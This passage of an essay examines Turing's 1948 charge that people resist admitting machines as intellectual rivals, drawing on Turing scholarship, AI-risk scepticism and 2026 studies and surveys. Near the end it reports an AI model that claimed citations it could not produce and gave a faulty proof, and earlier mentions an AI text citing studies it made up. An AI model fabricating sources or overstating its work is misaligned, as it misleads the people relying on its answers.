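Gonçalves has given the fullest account of Turing's humour, and his view has changed. In his doctoral thesis, Gonçalves (2020) wrote that the future Turing foretold could be seen as "a dystopia just as much as a utopia". By 2023 he favoured the utopian view and read Turing's remarks as satire against chauvinists of every kind, especially intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would take over intellectual work, turn it into routine and so help to spread power more evenly.

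Gonçalves has several grounds for reading Turing's remarks as more than a joke. Turing returned to the subject every year from 1947 to 1951, which would be strange for a passing joke. Denis Williams, a contemporary at King's College, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". After Turing's death, his old opponent Jefferson told Turing's mother that he was "a sort of scientific Shelley", and Gonçalves takes the comparison with the radical poet more seriously than Jefferson may have done. Turing's mother also remembered his fondness for Dickens and Butler, who both wrote satire with a serious purpose.

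The 1947 lecture supports Gonçalves well, because the masters it describes protect their position with gibberish. The 1948 report supports him much less. Turing thought the unwillingness was just as common among other people as among intellectuals, so a farm labourer with no authority to protect would be as likely to feel it as a professor. Turing also wrote of rivals to mankind, not to one class. He did say that intellectual people have more to lose, but he did not say that they would lose power.

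*A Heretical Theory*, which Gonçalves treats as part of the same argument, raises a further difficulty. In it Turing expected the machines to take control, and it is hard to see how that would distribute power among people. Gonçalves points out that Turing imagined machines as the property of individuals, who would raise them like children. Part of the evidence is a joke that Max Newman remembered, about proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine had said that morning, which is weak support for a political programme.

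Robin Gandy's recollection suggests a simpler reason for the jokes. Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, said that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently, and wit is useful for that. But the 1948 report went to his employers, so he was not writing to win over the public. The passage about rivals is also drier than anything he wrote on the subject later, and it makes sense without a hidden joke.

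### From doubts about thinking machines to doubts about AI risk

People who present Turing as an early voice on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, usually quote his 1951 remarks, in which he spoke of danger and of machines taking control. *Maquinaria inteligente* (Alvy, 2026), a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, continued this practice in October 2026 by introducing *A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a premonitory essay.

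The idea behind reason (a) has also been used to explain why some people dismiss the risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections to worrying about AI into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. "Heads in the Sand" is the last of the biased objections, after items such as "Keep it Quiet", the advice to avoid discussing the dangers publicly because researchers might lose funding. The "Heads in the Sand" entry quotes the objection and Turing's short dismissal of it from the 1950 paper, and Yampolskiy adds no answer of his own.

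Turing's objector starts from the premise that thinking machines would be dreadful, whereas a sceptic about AI risk may accept that machines will think but reject that premise. The two positions coincide only when the sceptic dismisses the risk on the grounds that very capable AI is impossible. Yampolskiy lists that view separately, as a technical objection.

Yampolskiy thinks many AI researchers and technology executives have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Their motive differs from that of Turing's intellectual people, who would lose something if machines could think. An AI company has a great deal to lose if such machines prove impossible, so it has an interest in believing that they are possible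 and denying that they are dangerous.

A passage by Seth Baum, which Yampolskiy quotes, is much closer to the 1948 remark. Baum has written on misinformation about superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He writes that superintelligence "could pose an especially pronounced threat to people's sense of self-worth", and that people may find it hard to feel good about themselves if computers would soon supersede them. For some, he says, this could be a significant reason to reject information about superintelligence "even if that information is true". Turing described much the same feeling, threat and resulting disbelief.

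Baum is more cautious than Turing, saying only that this could happen to some people. He also suggests a possible remedy, since he thinks people become more receptive to threatening information once their sense of self-worth has been "firmed up". Turing was joking when he offered consolation in 1950, but Baum seems to mean something like it seriously. Yampolskiy himself relies on education and thinks it difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Turing had expected arguments to have little effect on people who hold the view for emotional reasons.

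Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) were more hesitant about motives in a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They promise at the outset to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic's argument has an ulterior motive. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is safer, since a survey of published arguments gives little direct evidence of why people made them.

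Recent work on the 1948 report has drawn on other passages. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) uses the report's closing section to explain why Turing did not want experts as judges in his 1950 test. Ordinary people may be too quick to imagine intelligence in a machine, as users of the chatbot ELIZA were in the 1960s. Experts may be too quick to dismiss a machine's intelligence because they can explain and predict what it does. The article connects this with the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

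*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* says that Turing regarded experts as biased. The connection to his 1948 report is useful, but the claim goes a little further than Turing did. He does not say in the report that the man who has found out the rules is wrong to withhold the word "intelligent". Temtsin and Bartneck also trace the test's origins to the report, including the ideas that a judge should ignore irrelevant physical features and that an intelligent machine may make mistakes.

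### Quotations and misquotations

The 1948 sentence itself seems to have few documented uses. Gonçalves quotes reason (a) in full to show that Turing's later remarks continued an argument he had already made, but Gonçalves is writing about Turing's view of society rather than AI risk. The sentence is short, striking and easy to quote out of context, which makes mistakes likely.

Later in the same work, Gonçalves summarizes the 1948 report as extending Turing's charge to intellectual people and their unwillingness to admit rivals. He omits Turing's statement that the unwillingness is as common among other people. The shortened version supports the satirical reading much better than the full one does.

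Another documented error is mixing the 1951 texts together. Proudfoot quotes Turing's estimate that the danger would come "within the next millennium", then writes "And then, he said," and quotes his expectation that the machines would take control. The estimate comes from the broadcast of May 1951, but the expectation comes from *A Heretical Theory*, which sets no such time limit for it. She also presents the remark about the pig and the rat as his reply to the newspapers that had protested at his comments in *The Times*, although he made it almost two years later.

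Readers could mistakenly credit the 1948 sentence to the 1950 paper, though this confusion is not documented. The paper is far better known, and its heads-in-the-sand objection expresses a similar thought. A reader who made this mistake would miss the change in what Turing said about intellectual people. The 1948 report could also be confused with the 1951 talk, since the report is titled "Intelligent Machinery" and the talk's title begins with the same words. Anyone who took them for the same text could easily date Turing's prediction of machine control to 1948 instead of 1951.

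Quoting the sentence as a warning would also be a mistake, because Turing was explaining disbelief, not predicting harm. The word "superseded" could mislead a reader here, but he used it about another animal species. Proudfoot comes close to this mistake with the 1951 broadcast. She reports Hawking's warning that AIs would supersede humans and notes that Turing had used "that very word", but he used it about animals in the broadcast too.

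## Whether the charge is true and what it proves

Turing claimed in 1948 that people resist admitting that machines could rival them, that intellectual people resist as much as anyone and have more to lose, and that those who admit the possibility find it disagreeable. In his short reply to this resistance, he added that working machines would probably have some effect on the unwilling. He had no data on any of this. Psychologists and pollsters have since collected some, mostly for other purposes, and it fits some of the four claims much better than others.

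### The AI effect and human uniqueness

The usual evidence for resistance is the AI effect, most often illustrated with chess. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that chess counted as a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves, after which people largely abandoned the "chess test". Klowden and Tao ask whether we would have to "move the goalposts once again" if future systems could also explain and defend their own creative work.

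Either wounded pride or ordinary learning would produce this pattern. People assumed that good chess needed general intelligence because the only good players they knew were human. They learned from chess programs that search was enough, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. We cannot use this history to tell the two explanations apart, because people learned what the task required at the same time as the machine succeeded at it.

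In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) looked for a defensive reaction in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were attributes that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as humour and love. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), a survey of 200 people supported this division. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In later studies, Santoro and Monin considered whether participants were only guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce the effect.

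Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to rate the attributes that people share with AI as less essential to being human, but they did not. Readers considered logic as essential as before. This "AI effect" therefore differs somewhat from the familiar one, in which people devalue whatever machines have learned to do. Someone can decide that love matters more than they had thought and still admit that a machine reasons as well as we do. The finding is closer to the "grain of comfort" Turing noticed in 1951, when speakers kept naming some human characteristic that they said no machine could imitate. It may also be out of date. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made it familiar, and ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

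A more direct test keeps the work the same and changes only the authorship label. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells one incident in 99 styles, and had the AI model GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. People chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Because the passages were the same in every condition, the difference of 13.7 percentage points between the two labelled conditions came from the labels.

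This resembles the double standard that Turing complained of in 1947, but pride may not be the cause. The human label named Queneau, so some readers may have favoured a famous author over an unknown one. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on the AI judges. Those judges, 13 AI models, had shown a bias of 34.3 points in the main experiment, about two and a half times the human figure. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed it from human culture during training. Human pride may therefore be an indirect cause of the models' bias, but a judge can evidently have the bias without any pride of its own.

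*Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments in which people rated the same artwork as less creative when told that AI had made it. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reports a similar result for music from two experiments, with 50 and 372 participants. In both papers, the effect was stronger among people who thought creativity uniquely human. Turing would have expected this, but it also follows from applying a belief consistently. People who believe that only humans can be creative have to conclude that a picture made by AI is not creative, even if they take no comfort in that belief.

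Measuring the feeling of threat itself would help. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat* measured threat to human uniqueness in one of six studies on willingness to work with AI, but only after participants had stated their willingness, so the study cannot show that feeling threatened made anyone reluctant.

Art and music are also only loosely related to "intellectual power". Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, came closer by asking people to rate the logical argument in two unlabelled texts, one by AI and one by a person. A group of 80 who had received instruction in logical reasoning gave the AI text 3.46 on average and the human text 3.78. A group of 49 without instruction gave the AI text 3.56 and the human text 4.20, and only this group's gap was statistically significant. At least nine in ten in each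 group could tell which text was the AI's. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about AI influenced the ratings. But the experiment used a single pair of texts, so the human author may have argued better. Participants also gave their opinions of AI writing after scoring the texts, so the scores may have influenced the opinions.

So people do tend to rate creative work lower when they believe a machine made it. It is plausible that they do this to avoid admitting a rival, but these experiments don't prove it.

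### What intellectual people have to lose

In 1947, Turing's first example of people with something to lose was his own profession. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly mathematicians, from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Asked whether the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had fallen.

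Expecting to lose a career to AI is closer to admitting a rival than to denying one, though an employer may replace someone with a worse substitute. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing AI over a postdoc who cost twenty times as much, trusting the claims of companies that profit from the choice. Others plainly saw the machines as rivals. One felt that AI had "cheapened" years of earlier papers, because it could now produce many of them in one attempt. Another wondered how hiring committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". Turing did not specify what intellectual people had to lose, and these answers suggest that they could lose standing as well as jobs.

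The survey cannot show whether mathematicians are more or less unwilling than other people to admit intellectual rivals, because it has no comparison group. Brandenberger et al. recruited volunteers through colleagues and word of mouth, and they warn against treating the results as rigorous data. One respondent complained that the researchers never asked what people thought of AI's competence, which is the most important question for testing Turing's claim.

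Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, did ask two groups about competence. They found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the August samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", an option the staff did not have, and the researchers left those answers out.

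These forecasts are tied to dates, so someone who does not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may still expect one by 2040. The other 61% of adults are therefore not all refusing to admit a rival. Anthropic's staff are not representative of intellectual people in general, because they chose to work on AI, use it daily, and benefit if it succeeds. Their answers do show that people can readily admit that a machine may soon do most of their work, at least when they have something to gain.

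Surveys of worry about AI also count against the charge. Anthropic found that worry about losing work to AI was almost 10 points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school. A separate Anthropic study found that people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their work three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Worry is not the same as admission, but it would be odd for worry to rise with education if educated people refused to consider that machines might rival them. Turing may have been right about the scholars of 1948, for whom the rival was hypothetical, but his claim describes those of 2026 poorly.

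### Whether the prospect is disagreeable

Turing said that those who admit the possibility of intellectual rivals "all agree" in disliking it. Taken literally, this is false. One of the young mathematicians was "genuinely excited" to see AI answer questions that had interested them, although they missed the struggle of working on a problem. Another was relaxed about machines taking over research: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." AI experts, who presumably take capable machines seriously, are also less worried than the public. In surveys summarized by Robert Wiblin, 25% of experts and 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses from AI.

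The charge holds up better as a claim about most people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US poll from May 2026 in which people chose between two statements about AI. The first, that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing human beings "in most tasks", was chosen by 64%. The other 36% chose the second, that AI would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from "most routine tasks". However, the statements describe different futures. A person could welcome the end of routine work and still hate the idea of a machine that did nearly everything, so the poll may understate dislike of such a machine.

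The mathematicians often disliked the prospect for practical reasons, such as funding, hiring and the fear that someone else would use AI to solve their problem first. Some thought AI raised much bigger concerns than its effect on mathematics. One compared worrying about researchers' lives to a dinosaur wondering whether the shadow of an incoming meteor would spoil a beach trip. These reasons have little to do with pride in human intellect.

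### Whether working machines changed minds

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances, and in September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions in October. Most of the mathematicians had lowered their career expectations even before that release, which is at least the "some effect" that Turing predicted.

Public opinion moved less. When the pollsters put the same questions to 7,613 US adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, according to the Korean summary. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, is a weaker example of a changed mind than he might seem. The Decoder describes him as moving from initial scepticism to cautious use of AI, but he had predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026, so the later results confirmed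 his forecast more than they changed his mind.

This prediction is also in some tension with the charge. Turing made the prediction about people whose objection was "purely emotional" and whom he did not expect to persuade by argument. But someone who changes their mind when the machine works may have been waiting for evidence. The faster doubters changed their minds in 2026, the less their earlier doubt looks like a refusal to face facts.

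### Arguing from motive

Even if all four claims were true, it would not follow that machines can think, because a motive for disbelieving something does not make it true. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy. Turing did not commit it, because he offered people's unwillingness to admit rivals only as one explanation of a view they held without argument, and he argued for machine intelligence separately.

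Whether people are wrong about machines is a separate question from whether they are proud. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that deep mathematical conjectures were "still currently out of reach of a completely autonomous AI". They added that events might overtake anything they said, and within about two months AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture. Both used AI in their research and argued for its wider use, so wounded pride probably doesn't explain their caution. A vain professor who insisted in 1948 that no existing machine could think would still have been right.

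A motive matters when we rely on someone's word. If a professor says that machines will never do original research and gives no reason, we have only the professor's judgement to go on, and it is fair to ask what might have influenced it. Once the professor gives a reason, we can examine the reason instead.

People who accept machines as intellectual rivals can be accused of bias too. Yampolskiy quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yampolskiy applies this to AI developers who dismiss the risks, but a salary can also depend on believing that one's product rivals the human mind. One of the mathematicians wrote of people with a "financial motive to present their tool as an all-powerful, separate-from-human thing". Anyone could make the same point about the 91% of Anthropic staff,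 and it would prove just as little. They may be right, since they build and use the most advanced models every day.

The charge becomes empty if every doubt counts as pride, because any reason a doubter gives can then be dismissed as invented to protect their pride, and nothing could count against the charge. Whoever makes it therefore has to say beforehand how a proud doubter would behave differently from an honest one. A proud doubter might rate the same proof lower once told that a machine wrote it, or might replace each refuted objection with a new one while staying just as certain. One of the mathematicians made Turing's charge with suitable care, writing that much of the resistance to AI was "motivated by emotions instead of rationality", but adding that this did not invalidate the rational case against it.

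### Seeing intelligence where there is little

Feeling can also lead people to credit machines with too much intelligence. This is usually called the ELIZA effect, after the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Weizenbaum set out to build the simplest possible program, scripted with psychological prompts, to see whether people would attribute intelligence to it. The article uses the 1948 report's remarks on chess and on the "temptation to imagine intelligence" to argue that Turing was already aware of the tendency.

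The word "temptation" supports this reading, although Turing never said outright that the person who sees intelligence is mistaken. He was clearer in the 1951 broadcast, where he warned that someone could arrange a machine's education so that the machine automatically took on a form chosen in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He evidently thought that a machine could appear to have learned something that its makers had put there.

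Experiments confirm that people make this error too. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants rated an artificial agent as more competent than another person although the two had performed identically. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations, larger than many effects in psychology. Similarly, Cun and colleagues found that readers who preferred the AI text praised it for citing relevant studies that the AI had made up.

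### A doubter with a technical reason

One of the mathematicians tested an AI on a lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one. The AI correctly answered that the lemma was true. It also said that the lemma was well known, which the mathematician doubted, and claimed that there were citations in the literature but failed to produce them. The proof it gave was faulty. The mathematician called the exercise "a complete and utter waste of time and money".

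Quoting Turing on rivals would not answer this, because the proof was faulty whatever the mathematician felt about machines. A critic could fairly ask, however, whether the mathematician would have dismissed a graduate student after one bad proof. Turing asked for this kind of "fair play" in 1947. If not, the mathematician has a double standard, which might come from pride, from annoyance at having paid for the tool, or from the reasonable expectation that a student would learn from the mistake.

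The proper reply is the same whether or not the mathematician is proud. One lemma is a very small sample, the mathematician does not name the model, and other AI systems proved much harder results in the same year.

Another respondent found AI "deeply incompetent at original research". To explain why colleagues reported otherwise, the respondent suggested that some mathematicians tend to play down their own contributions and could now credit AI instead. Here a doubter is arguing from the motives of believers. Some mathematicians may be too modest in this way, but modesty cannot explain a correct proof that an AI system found without a mathematician's help.
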